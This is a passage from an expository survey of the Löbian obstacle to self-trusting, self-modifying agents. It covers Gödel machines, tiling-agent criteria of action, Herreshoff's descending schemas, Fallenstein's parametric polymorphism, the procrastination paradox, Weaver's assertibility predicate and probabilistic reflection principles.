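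It is less clear what the machine can prove about a successor that keeps rewriting itself. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem guards against destructive later changes because it already takes into account every later change that the present one affects. This is true of any proof the machine finds, but it doesn't show that such a proof exists.

Two of his examples differ in this respect. In one, the machine begins with a long set-up phase in an environment where the best policy is to press a lever for ever, and a short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. The successor's whole future is known, so the proof does not depend on anything the successor might later prove. In the other example, the proposed rewrite doubles the speed of part of the machine's proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit may be easy to prove, whatever its exact size.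 But a faster searcher is better only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the only guarantee about those rewrites is that they will come with proofs. If the axioms were inconsistent, a faster searcher would just reach a bad rewrite sooner. The proof therefore seems to need an inference from "the axioms prove that this rewrite is useful" to "this rewrite is useful", and Löb's theorem prevents the axioms from supplying that inference in general. If the lifetime is finite and the environment predictable, the machine could in principle trace every remaining step of its life instead, but this would take longer than its lifetime.

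### The criterion of action

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff isolated this step in a much simpler setting. They refined the work with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. They treated self-modification as a special case of building a successor, one that has nearly the same code and takes over the same hardware.

Their basic agent lives in a deterministic world and reasons in a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic. It has a goal, and it can always do nothing. Its criterion of action is that it performs an action b only if it has proved in T:

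if I do b, then either nothing of consequence happens or the goal is achieved.

We call this statement Safe(b). The agent does not have to prove that b is the best available action, which it could do only in trivial cases.

In one example, an agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, loses $1,000 if it writes any other numbers, and earns $0 if it leaves the registers alone. An agent that finds 2 and 6 can prove that writing them earns $20, so it is allowed to act.

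Now suppose that a parent considers leaving the task to a successor that also reasons in T and has the same criterion. The parent has to prove that building the successor is safe, and it would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor writes a pair b only if it has a proof in T of Safe(b).
2. So if the successor writes b, then □Safe(b).
3. So if the successor writes b, then Safe(b).

The parent can establish the first two lines by reading the successor's code. To get from the second to the third, it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every pair b. This is a soundness schema for T, the theory in which the parent reasons. By Löb's theorem, T proves the schema only for those pairs that it already proves to be safe, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

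The parent can't prove that an equally competent successor will avoid even a simple mistake, such as writing the numbers 3 and 5. Their product is 15, so the parent can prove that writing them would lose $1,000. But to prove that the successor won't write them, it must show that T has no proof of Safe(3, 5). An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T could prove that even one sentence has no proof in T, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T can't do this.

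In this case the parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers and writes them only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove that this test is sound, just as it can for the factoring verifier. The obstacle arises when the successor may act on anything it can prove. A parent that knows a suitable test in advance doesn't need to allow that, but no such test is known for most goals worth pursuing.

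### The Vingean principle

The parent could also avoid the problem by predicting exactly what the successor will do. If it predicts that the successor will write 2 and 6, it can prove that those numbers are correct and approve the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this solution with what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, which says that a parent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. One reason to build a successor is that it may find better actions than the parent can, so a parent that already knew those actions would gain little by building it. Similarly, the programmers of a strong chess engine expect it to win but cannot predict its moves.

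In the formalism, the principle means the parent may refer to the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "for every b, if the successor does b, then it has proved Safe(b)". The parent may check that the successor's motors start only when the successor has a valid proof, but it may not approve the successor by simulating its choice. Schmidhuber's lever-pressing rewrite does not meet the principle, because its proof relies on predicting everything the successor will do. The faster proof searcher would be a Vingean successor.

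### Why every chain of trust ends

A parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ, as in the progressions of Turing and Feferman. An agent that reasons in T₅ can complete the argument above for a T₄ successor, because T₅ includes the schema "if T₄ proves A, then A". The T₄ agent can approve a T₃ successor in the same way, and so on down to T₀. The T₀ agent has no reflection principle for T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T₀.

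Each step down also reduces the agent's mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which responds to each cut by growing copies of nearby branches. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because Peano arithmetic proves that it has a proof for every height, and T₁ adds the principle that such proofs are correct. A T₁ agent could therefore rely on a strategy that its T₀ successor could not justify in general.

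A chain of successors that starts from an infinite ordinal can be longer, but it is still finite. An agent that uses the pooled theory T_ω can trust T₁₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it has no reflection principle for T_ω as a whole. Its successor must therefore use Tₙ for some particular n, which leaves at most n further steps. An agent that starts at T_ω₊₁ can approve a T_ω agent, whose own successor must use some Tₙ. In general, each approved successor has a smaller ordinal than its parent, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever because every nonempty set of ordinals has a least member.

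A theory can prove the consistency of another that is not weaker than it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic with methods that amount to a theory neither stronger nor weaker than it, since each proves things that the other cannot. But two consistent theories cannot each prove the other consistent. Suppose A proves that B is consistent, and B proves that A is consistent. If A were inconsistent, B could prove this by checking a proof of the contradiction. Since B also proves that A is consistent, B would then be inconsistent. A can prove this implication, and it also proves that B is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, A is then inconsistent.

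### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three ways to change the agent so that it can approve its equals.

The first is to loosen the definition of an acceptable action. Let OK(b) hold if b is safe or if T proves OK(b):

OK(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □OK(b).

The diagonal lemma provides such a formula, but the formula does not guarantee, as hoped, that a chain of proofs about proofs ends in a proof that b is safe. The definition makes □OK(b) → OK(b) trivially provable, so by Löb's theorem T proves OK(b) for every b. The agent would therefore write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000. OK(b) is Henkin's sentence with an added clause about safety.

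Another idea is to have each agent trust the next theory in an endless list. Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on all contain Peano arithmetic, and let each Uₙ also contain the schema "if Uₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". No theory on the list trusts itself, and none seems weaker than the one before. But U₀ is inconsistent, because the theories all have the same form. Raising every index in a U₀ proof by one gives a U₁ proof, and U₀ can prove that this always works. If U₀ proved 0 = 1, which contains no index to change, then U₁ would prove it too, and by the schema 0 = 1 would be true. U₀ can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent. A later repair with "descending" schemas keeps the endless list and blocks the renumbering.

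Under the remaining proposal, an action is acceptable if it is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on to any depth. The formula Deep(b) expresses this criterion by stating that, for some number k, putting k boxes in front of Safe(b) gives a true statement. Suppose a successor acts on a proof of Deep(b). If the parent knew k, it could add one more box and still meet the criterion. But the successor may have proved only that some k exists, without identifying it. The parent then has □Deep(b) and needs Deep(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves □Deep(b) → Deep(b) only if it already proves Deep(b).

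Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a smaller example of the same difficulty, which he credits to Cameron Freer. Suppose an agent may act if it proves A, or □A, or □□A, and so on. It might prove "A or □A" without proving any sentence on that list. Either alternative ought to permit the action, but the criterion doesn't cover their disjunction. The agent also can't just delete the boxes from whatever it proves. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves that it is consistent, then it proves 0 = 1". Removing both mentions of proving leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

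### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four requirements for a successful repair. One of them, *indefinitely tiling trust*, is that an agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, without end and without the theories becoming weaker. The chains of ordinals do not meet this requirement.

*Naturalistic trust* is trust in another system in the environment that reasons in the same way as the agent. In Weaver's version, a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs and report when it finds one. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in its own theory, but it can't act on the report alone. It has to retrieve the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

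*Reflective trust* is the corresponding trust in oneself. Without it, an agent may find a short proof that a statement is provable but be unable to act on the statement because the full proof is too long to write out. The problem also affects plans that rely on the agent's own later decisions. Suppose someone offers the agent $10 to shut down permanently. It can prove that accepting earns $10, but if it stays on, it can prove only that it will have proved its later actions safe, not that they will be safe. It may therefore find a proof in favour of shutting down and none in favour of carrying on.

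Weaver points out that the designer can handle his examples of naturalistic and reflective trust with a small change, letting a proof of □A permit any action that a proof of A permits. This change does not solve the problem of successors, though. If parent and successor both use the wider criterion, the successor may act on a proof of □Safe(b). The parent can then establish only □□Safe(b), which starts the stack of boxes that failed above.

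Under the last requirement, *reflectively coherent quantified belief*, if an agent proves that for every number n it can prove A(n), it should also be able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Peano arithmetic does not meet this requirement in the hydra game, where it proves that it has a proof for each height but cannot prove the statement for all heights.

### Weaver's puzzle about instances and generalisations

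Yudkowsky and Herreshoff connect this requirement with a puzzle in the philosophy of mathematics that Nik Weaver raised in 2005 in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. The puzzle concerns predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets up from below. On the standard account, due to Feferman and Kurt Schütte, a predicativist can establish every ordinal below a certain ordinal Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. A sequence of ordinals approaches Γ₀, and the same kind of argument leads from each one to the next. So on this account, the predicativist can take every step but cannot see that all the steps work.

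Weaver finds this hard to believe. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some collection, he argues, that person should be able to see it too, and then go further, for example by asserting that the collection is consistent. He considers whether the person might reject infinite collections or lack the language to state the generalisation. But predicativists accept induction on the natural numbers, which seems to be all they need to pass from "each step works" to "every step works". He repeated the objection in *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009), where he could find no coherent position that would accept every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself.

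Weaver proved in 2013 that a rational agent's formal theory cannot fully meet the requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief if the theory is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms a machine can list. Let S be such a theory, and let A(g) be "g is not a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves that each instance of A(g) is provable, by the reasoning behind the contrived selector in the debate over Artemov's proof. If S could infer from this that A(g) holds for every g, it would prove its own consistency.

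Every such theory is therefore in the position that Weaver found implausible for a person. His theorem rules out meeting the requirement for all formulas at once, so an agent might still meet it for some useful class of formulas. Weaver also thinks that an agent that proves every instance of a generalisation is provable can reasonably be allowed the same actions as if it had proved the generalisation itself, which it may be unable to do.

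### A test problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present their formalism as a test problem. They looked for a definite failure in a simple model in order to begin describing a decision criterion that reproduces itself stably. They do not predict that the Löbian obstacle will block real AI, and they do not propose the formalism as an AI design.

There is good evidence that the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent a system from improving itself. Programmers change software every day without proving that the changes are good, and evolution produced people who revise their own methods without solving anything like the obstacle. These examples are weaker evidence that a system can keep the same goal through a very long series of rewrites, since neither programmers nor evolution had to achieve that with high reliability. Real agents will also mostly rely on probabilities, to which the impossibility proofs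 do not directly apply. But an agent that is 99% sure of its successor's conclusions still needs a reason for that confidence, and in 2013 no one had a complete account of how a probabilistic agent could justify it for a successor that reasons the same way.

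## 2012 to 2024: repairs that keep proof as the standard of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also describes two constructions that avoid the Löbian obstacle, one by Marcello Herreshoff and one by Benja Fallenstein. In both, an agent still acts only on proof, and it can approve a successor that approves another, and so on indefinitely. Later proposals changed the logic of belief, the definition of trust, or what the proof has to establish.

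### Herreshoff's descending schemas

The endless list of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … failed because the theories all had the same form, which allowed renumbering. Herreshoff keeps the list but adds a condition that differs from one theory to the next.

The condition is a statement ψ(n) that Peano arithmetic proves for each particular number, but not for all numbers at once. A suitable choice is "no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Theory Rₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for each formula A(x), the axiom

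ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁A(x) → A(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Rₙ₊₁.

If ZF is consistent, Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on, each by a finite calculation. Every Rₙ therefore proves "if Rₙ₊₁ proves A, then A", for every A. But the renumbering argument no longer works, because turning a proof in R₀ into a proof in R₁ requires replacing the calculation for ψ(0) with one for ψ(1), and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that such calculations always succeed.

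The definition looks circular because R₀ refers to R₁, which refers to R₂, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. The proof covers the simpler list without the condition.

If ZF is consistent, then so is R₀. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let m be the least such number. No ordinary number encodes such a proof, so m is one of the "infinite" numbers of a non-standard model. In this model ψ(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Rₘ hold trivially and everything Rₘ proves is true of the model's numbers. The extra axioms of Rₘ₋₁ are that what Rₘ proves is true, so they hold too. ZF is strong enough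 to carry this argument by induction down to R₀. Every theorem of R₀ is therefore true of the model's numbers, so R₀ does not prove a contradiction.

The theorems of R₀ are not all true of the ordinary numbers, though. Adding the statement "ψ(n) holds for every n" to each theory removes the conditions and gives back the original list, which is inconsistent. R₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, and so that ZF is inconsistent, even though it also proves ψ(0), ψ(1) and every other particular case.

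Consistency is enough for claims that every number passes a computable test, so an agent could rely on R₀ for a claim such as "at no time does the reactor overheat", if a program can compute the reactor's state at each time. It couldn't rely on R₀ for claims that something will eventually happen. If someone promised to pay the agent a prize when a computer search finds a contradiction in ZF, the agent could prove that the prize will arrive, and it would wait for ever.

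An agent that reasons in R₀ can now build a successor that reasons in R₁ and acts on whatever it proves. The successor is strictly weaker, because R₀ proves everything that R₁ proves and also proves R₁ consistent. But every theory in the sequence contains Peano arithmetic, uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic, uniform reflection for the resulting theory, and so on for any finite number of steps, so every agent in the chain can prove that the player always wins the hydra game.

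*Waterfall Truth Predicates* uses a similar descent with truth in place of proof. Its language has infinitely many numbered truth predicates, and each applies to sentences that contain only truth predicates with higher numbers. The post shows that this theory restores the list without the condition.

### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's construction, called parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every agent. The name comes from programming, where it means writing code that works the same way for any type of data. Here the unspecified item is a number instead of a type.

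The theory, P, adds to the language of arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for some number that P does not identify. Its axioms are those of Peano arithmetic and, for each formula A(x, κ),

κ > 0 → ∀x (□A(x, κ) → A(x, κ − 1)).

The box means provability in P itself. If the schema ended in A(x, κ) and P could prove κ > 0, Löb's theorem would make P inconsistent. Instead, a proof about κ supports only a conclusion about κ − 1.

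P's theorems are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for, by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the schema is trivially true because its condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose all theorems are true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. The schema is then the claim that if A(x, κ) is provable, A holds of x and n. This is true because a provable A(x, κ) is a theorem, and all theorems are true when κ is n.

To use P, an agent needs a criterion of action that mentions κ. It performs an action only if it has proved in P that the action keeps things safe for κ steps. A parent can then approve a successor with the same theory and the same criterion:

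1. The successor acts only if it has proved that its action keeps things safe for κ steps.
2. By the schema, if κ > 0, its action does keep things safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building the successor takes one step, which the parent can check directly.
4. Building the successor therefore keeps things safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.

If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the theory never weakens. Since P's theorems hold for every value of κ, the designers can conclude that the chain stays safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot conclude this, because P has no rule for passing from "safe for κ steps" to "safe for every number of steps".

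The two constructions compare as follows on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements.

| Requirement | Descending schemas | Parametric polymorphism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indefinitely tiling trust | Met, with theories that stay above a fixed floor | Met, with one theory throughout |
| Naturalistic trust | Only towards systems whose theory has a higher index | Towards any system that uses P, but κ drops by 1 |
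| Reflective trust | Only towards a later self that has moved to a higher index | Towards itself, but κ drops by 1 |
| Reflectively coherent quantified belief | If Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ proves every instance, Rₙ proves the generalisation | If P proves that it proves every instance, it proves the generalisation for κ − 1, provided κ > 0 |

Neither construction meets the strict form of the last requirement, which is that a theory generalises from its own provable instances without changing the index or κ. By Weaver's theorem, no consistent theory of this sort can meet it.

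The drop in κ also affects claims that do not contain κ. If an assistant that uses P reports a proof that a bridge will hold, the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, the bridge will hold". The designers know that this conditional is true when κ is 1, so they know that the bridge will hold. They could let the agent act on such conditionals, but a successor with the same permission might act on a proof of one, and its parent could then conclude only "if κ > 1, the bridge will hold".

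### The procrastination paradox

An agent may trust its successors so much that no one does the work. Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2013 note, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a small example. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each time step, it can press the button or wait.

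Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, one for each time step, and let agent n reason in Herreshoff's Rₙ. An agent waits if it finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. Agent 0 reasons as follows:

1. Agent 1 will either press the button or wait.
2. If agent 1 waits, it has proved in R₁ that a later agent will press the button.
3. Whatever R₁ proves is true, so in that case a later agent will press it.
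4. Either way, someone after agent 0 presses the button, so agent 0 can wait.

Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, and so does every later agent about its successor. They all wait, so no agent ever presses the button. Each agent has a correct derivation in its own theory, but the conclusion is false. This can happen because the theories are consistent but not sound.

Agents with a sound theory cannot all put off pressing the button, because an agent waits only if it has proved that a later agent will press it, and whatever a sound theory proves is true. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory presses at once because it can't prove that its successor's conclusions are true. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that repairing the obstacle may bring the paradox back.

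Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox, since P is sound for every value of κ. If the successor waits because it has proved that someone will press the button, the parent can conclude only "if κ > 0, someone will press the button". That leaves the case κ = 0 open, so the parent presses. Changing the goal to "someone presses the button within κ steps" doesn't justify waiting either. When κ is 0, waiting does not achieve that goal, so P cannot prove that it does.

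Herreshoff's list cannot be made sound if each theory is to endorse everything the next one proves. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false claim of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, x and y together pass a certain test". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, recall that no machine can generate a list of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. A sound version of Herreshoff's list would contradict this result, because sound theories are 2-consistent and a theory that endorses all of another's theorems proves it 2-consistent. For lists that no machine can generate, Łełyk and Walsh find that whether such a list exists can depend on how one encodes it in arithmetic. But designers who want a program to build the successors need a list that a machine can generate.

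A list of sound theories is possible if each theory places less trust in the next. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents such a list, which came out of work with Paul Christiano. Each theory can endorse what the next one proves for claims of the form "every number passes this computable test". Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for every t. "Someone will press the button" does not have this form, so an agent cannot use a successor's proof of it as a reason to wait.

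Total reward over an endless future does not seem to have this form either, but Fallenstein and Soares show that it can if rewards are discounted. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, the rest of the future can add at most 1/8. An action is then at least as good as a default action exactly when, for all finite times T and T′, the action's discounted reward up to T, plus the most that could follow, is at least the default's discounted reward up to T′. A program that can compute the rewards and weights can check each comparison, so an agent can trust its successor's proofs that an action is at least as good as the default. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button soon, but only because it changes the goal to one that depends on when the button is pressed.

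Fallenstein and Soares argue that the method does not carry over to Gödel machines because a Gödel machine's default is to keep searching for proofs. To show that a rewrite is better than this default, the machine has to put an upper bound on how well its future search could turn out. If its axioms were inconsistent, that search could accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its axioms consistent.

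The procrastination paradox can also arise without formal proofs. *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox* replaces them with an oracle that gives probabilities for the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent has to press the button only if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. The oracle can consistently give probability 1 at every step while no agent ever presses the button.

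A commenter on that post identifies the flaw as a recursion with no base case. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown that must end, someone eventually presses the button. Another commenter doubts that agents could keep deferring forever in real life and finds it hard to take infinite decision problems seriously. The same commenter then gives the usual answer, that a person sees at once that the button will only get pressed if they press it now, so a theory that misses this has not captured how people reason. The example shows that an agent can satisfy a definition of trust at every step and still never achieve its goal. It is weak evidence about what real machines will do, since most tasks have deadlines.

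### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver leaves the soundness schema unproved and gives the agent a different conclusion to draw from a proof. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not anyone can write that justification in a particular formal system. Write Assert(A) for "A is assertible". The main axioms include:

- A → Assert(A)
- Assert(A → B) → (Assert(A) → Assert(B))
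- Assert(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n Assert(A(n)).

Weaver calls the principle A → Assert(A) "capture". He leaves out the converse, Assert(A) → A, because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including any that rely on it. He also drops the law of excluded middle, "B or not B", for sentences that contain Assert.

The liar paradox shows why these omissions matter. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "N is not assertible". If N holds, then N is not assertible, but by capture N is assertible, so N is false. The axiom Assert(N) → N would then imply that N is not assertible, which is equivalent to N, giving a contradiction. Without that axiom, the argument shows only that N is false. Adding excluded middle would let the system prove that a contradiction is assertible.

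Let S be a theory that extends Peano arithmetic, and let S⁺ be S with the new predicate, its axioms, and a further axiom that all the preceding axioms are assertible. S⁺ proves, by induction on the lines of a proof, that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. The earlier axioms are assertible by the further axiom, the further axiom is itself assertible by capture, and the rules of inference preserve assertibility.

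S⁺ can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. For each number g, it proves that S⁺ has a proof of "g is not a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the axiom about "for every n", so is the statement that no number is a proof of 0 = 1. This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because S⁺ cannot derive its consistency from the assertibility of its consistency.

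These results alone establish little about truth, because the axioms would still hold if every sentence were assertible, including false ones. Weaver proves separately, from outside the system, that if the axioms of S are true of the natural numbers and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S⁺ proves neither A nor Assert(A), nor Assert(Assert(A)), and so on. Consistency of S is not enough. For example, if S is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", then S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

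Weaver then adds a rule that lets an agent take an action given Assert(A) whenever it could take that action given A. The agent can now act on an assistant's report of a proof without checking the proof line by line. It can act when it has proved "A or □A", since either alternative makes A assertible. It can also act on a proof that every instance of a generalisation is provable, as if it had proved the generalisation. The designers have good reason to give the agent this rule because they believe that S is sound, although the agent itself cannot prove that assertible sentences are true.

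Delegation is harder because the agent has to approve every action its successor might take. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

To handle a successor that has to act, he uses an unspecified number, much as Fallenstein does. The first agent may act if it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible to depth κ₁, meaning that the statement has κ₁ copies of Assert in front of it. Its successor needs depth κ₂, the next agent κ₃, and so on, with each depth one less than the one before, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The successor's proof shows that its action achieves the goal to depth κ₂. The first agent knows that this is assertible, which adds one more Assert and gives depth κ₁, so it can activate the successor.

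Ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite set of these equations has a solution, and a proof can use only finitely many of them. The method repairs the earlier formula Deep(b), which failed because a successor might prove that some depth exists without saying which. Weaver names the depth without giving it a value. He calls his solution nonstandard, says the same of the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. His derivation requires only that each agent take some permitted action. Activating another agent counts as one, so each agent in a chain could activate the next without any of them pressing the button.

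### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for the error in the logic of belief. Philosophers and game theorists often model an agent's beliefs with an operator B, where BA means "the agent believes A". In KD45, a standard system, the agent believes every theorem, believes the consequences of its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and satisfies BA → BBA. The principle BA → BBA, called positive introspection, is the belief counterpart of D3.

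An agent that can also form self-referential beliefs then meets all the conditions for Löb's theorem. The logic assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, so "if I believe ⊥, then ⊥" is a theorem, and the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem the agent then believes ⊥, which contradicts the assumption. Ahrenbach says such a logic "crashes". A logic is Löb-safe if each operator either violates one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or lacks the assumption of consistency.

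Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. He considers this realistic for people and for machines like them. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. In the weaker one, an agent that believes A does not know that it fails to know A.

One of his models is meant to show that Löb's theorem fails in the stronger logic. In the actual situation, the agent considers only one situation possible, a different one in which p is false. In that second situation, the agent would consider only the second situation possible, so it would not believe p, and "if I believe p, then p" would be trivially true. In the actual situation, the agent therefore believes this conditional without believing p, contrary to Löb's theorem. But positive introspection also holds in this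 model, so the model can't show that dropping introspection makes the difference. The model also has no self-referential sentences, and without them even KD45 does not yield Löb's theorem.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has a more serious problem. Both logics keep the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N, which makes N true. We have just proved N, so the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This argument, the knower paradox, does not use introspection, so Löb-safety as Ahrenbach defines it does not protect a knowledge operator from self-reference.

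The argument does not apply to belief, since beliefs can be false. An agent with Ahrenbach's belief operator can believe that its beliefs are consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic with ordinary proofs cannot reach the same conclusion about itself. But Ahrenbach's agent has no general principle that its beliefs are true, and his logics do not describe actions or successors. An agent that acts on ordinary proofs also cannot adopt this repair, because Peano arithmetic proves D3.

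### The debate over "Escaping the Löbian Obstacle"

The LessWrong forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the definition of trust is at fault. The symbols of a logic L mean nothing until something connects them to the world, and L is sound only relative to that connection. A chess program that has no rule for castling may draw wrong conclusions about a game even if its reasoning is valid. No logic can prove that its own connection to the world is right, so every agent that acts on conclusions drawn in L already relies on an unproved belief that L is sound. According to the post, this belief applies equally to proofs in L from any other source. The agent should be less than certain of it and revise it when its conclusions turn out wrong.

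A commenter replied that this just creates a new system, L′, made up of L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent with L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its belief, so it still cannot trust itself. The post's author answered that a successor's further beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on proofs in L.

The commenter then distinguished an agent's "aliefs", the principles that guide its actions, from its "beliefs", those it explicitly endorses. According to the commenter, the obstacle is that an agent can trust another only if it believes the other's aliefs. The author proposed that it is enough for an agent to alieve the other's beliefs when those beliefs are sound. Agents could then trust each other as equals, without a hierarchy of theories. The author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs of 2013, but held that a definition of trust is clearly bad if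 an agent can't trust itself under it.

The commenter mainly objected that the post never specified a new agent, which seems right. Building a successor is an action. If agents may act only on proofs in L, the parent cannot prove that building the successor is safe. If they may also act on proofs in L′, the parent would have to trust its successor's proofs in L′, and the obstacle returns. A parent that uses L′ can build a successor restricted to L, but that successor cannot approve another like itself. The commenter later conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle had been unproductive.

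The post's idea works if the designers write the permission into the agents. Each agent could be allowed to do anything it has proved safe in L, and to build another agent with the same rules. If L is sound and building an agent does no harm in itself, the whole chain is safe, and no agent in it has to prove this. But this fixed permission gives the agents no way to judge a successor with different rules. They could also keep building successors forever without pressing the button.

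## 2013 to 2022: self-trust stated in probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can give a successor's conclusion partial weight, whereas one that acts only on proof must either accept the conclusion or ignore it. A definition of self-trust for probabilistic agents therefore has to specify how much weight to give. In 1984, long before anyone asked this question about self-modifying programs, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's present belief should match the belief they expect to hold later.

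### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Let p₀(A) be the probability that a person gives to A now, and p₁(A) the probability they will give it at some later time. Van Fraassen's principle, called Reflection, is

p₀(A | p₁(A) = r) = r,

where the bar means "given that". Someone who learns only that they will be 70% sure of a claim tomorrow should be 70% sure of it now. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to end up at 80% or at 40% should now be at 60%, the average. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes such a person as treating their future self as an expert.

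In a well-known counterexample by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who knows they are about to take LSQ should already be 99% sure they can fly, which is absurd.

Van Fraassen had supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair when they make them but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they will be under the influence of LSQ tonight, and a 1% chance that they could fly if so. A bookmaker can then do the following:

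1. Buy from them, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly. The sale is off if they don't take the drug.
2. Bet them 49 cents, at even odds, that they won't take it.
3. If they do take it, sell them back the same ticket for 99 cents, which now seems to them a fair price.

If the person takes the drug, the bookmaker makes 98 cents on the ticket and loses 49 cents on the side bet. If the person doesn't take it, the bookmaker wins the side bet. Either way, the person loses 49 cents.

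Briggs accepts the arithmetic but argues that this Dutch book reveals self-doubt, which is a less serious fault than incoherence. A person who expects to be drugged is right to doubt their later self. Briggs then derives a weaker principle from the laws of probability and a few idealising assumptions. A person should obey Reflection if they are certain that they will learn only truths and will update on them correctly. Updating correctly means that their new probability for A after learning E is their old probability for A given E. Someone nearly certain of both conditions should come close to obeying Reflection.

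One of the idealising assumptions is that people know their own present probabilities exactly. This assumption leads to a contradiction for a system that can form sentences about its own probabilities.

### Why exact self-knowledge is contradictory

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász worked on this problem in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can come very close to defining its own probabilities.

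Let P be a function that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. The draft requires P to be coherent, meaning that the models of the axioms can be weighted so that P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. Every theorem therefore has probability 1. The language also has a term, written here as P⌜A⌝, meant to stand for the number P(A). Coherence alone does not make the two agree. A coherent P could give probability 1 both to A and to the statement that P⌜A⌝ is 0.

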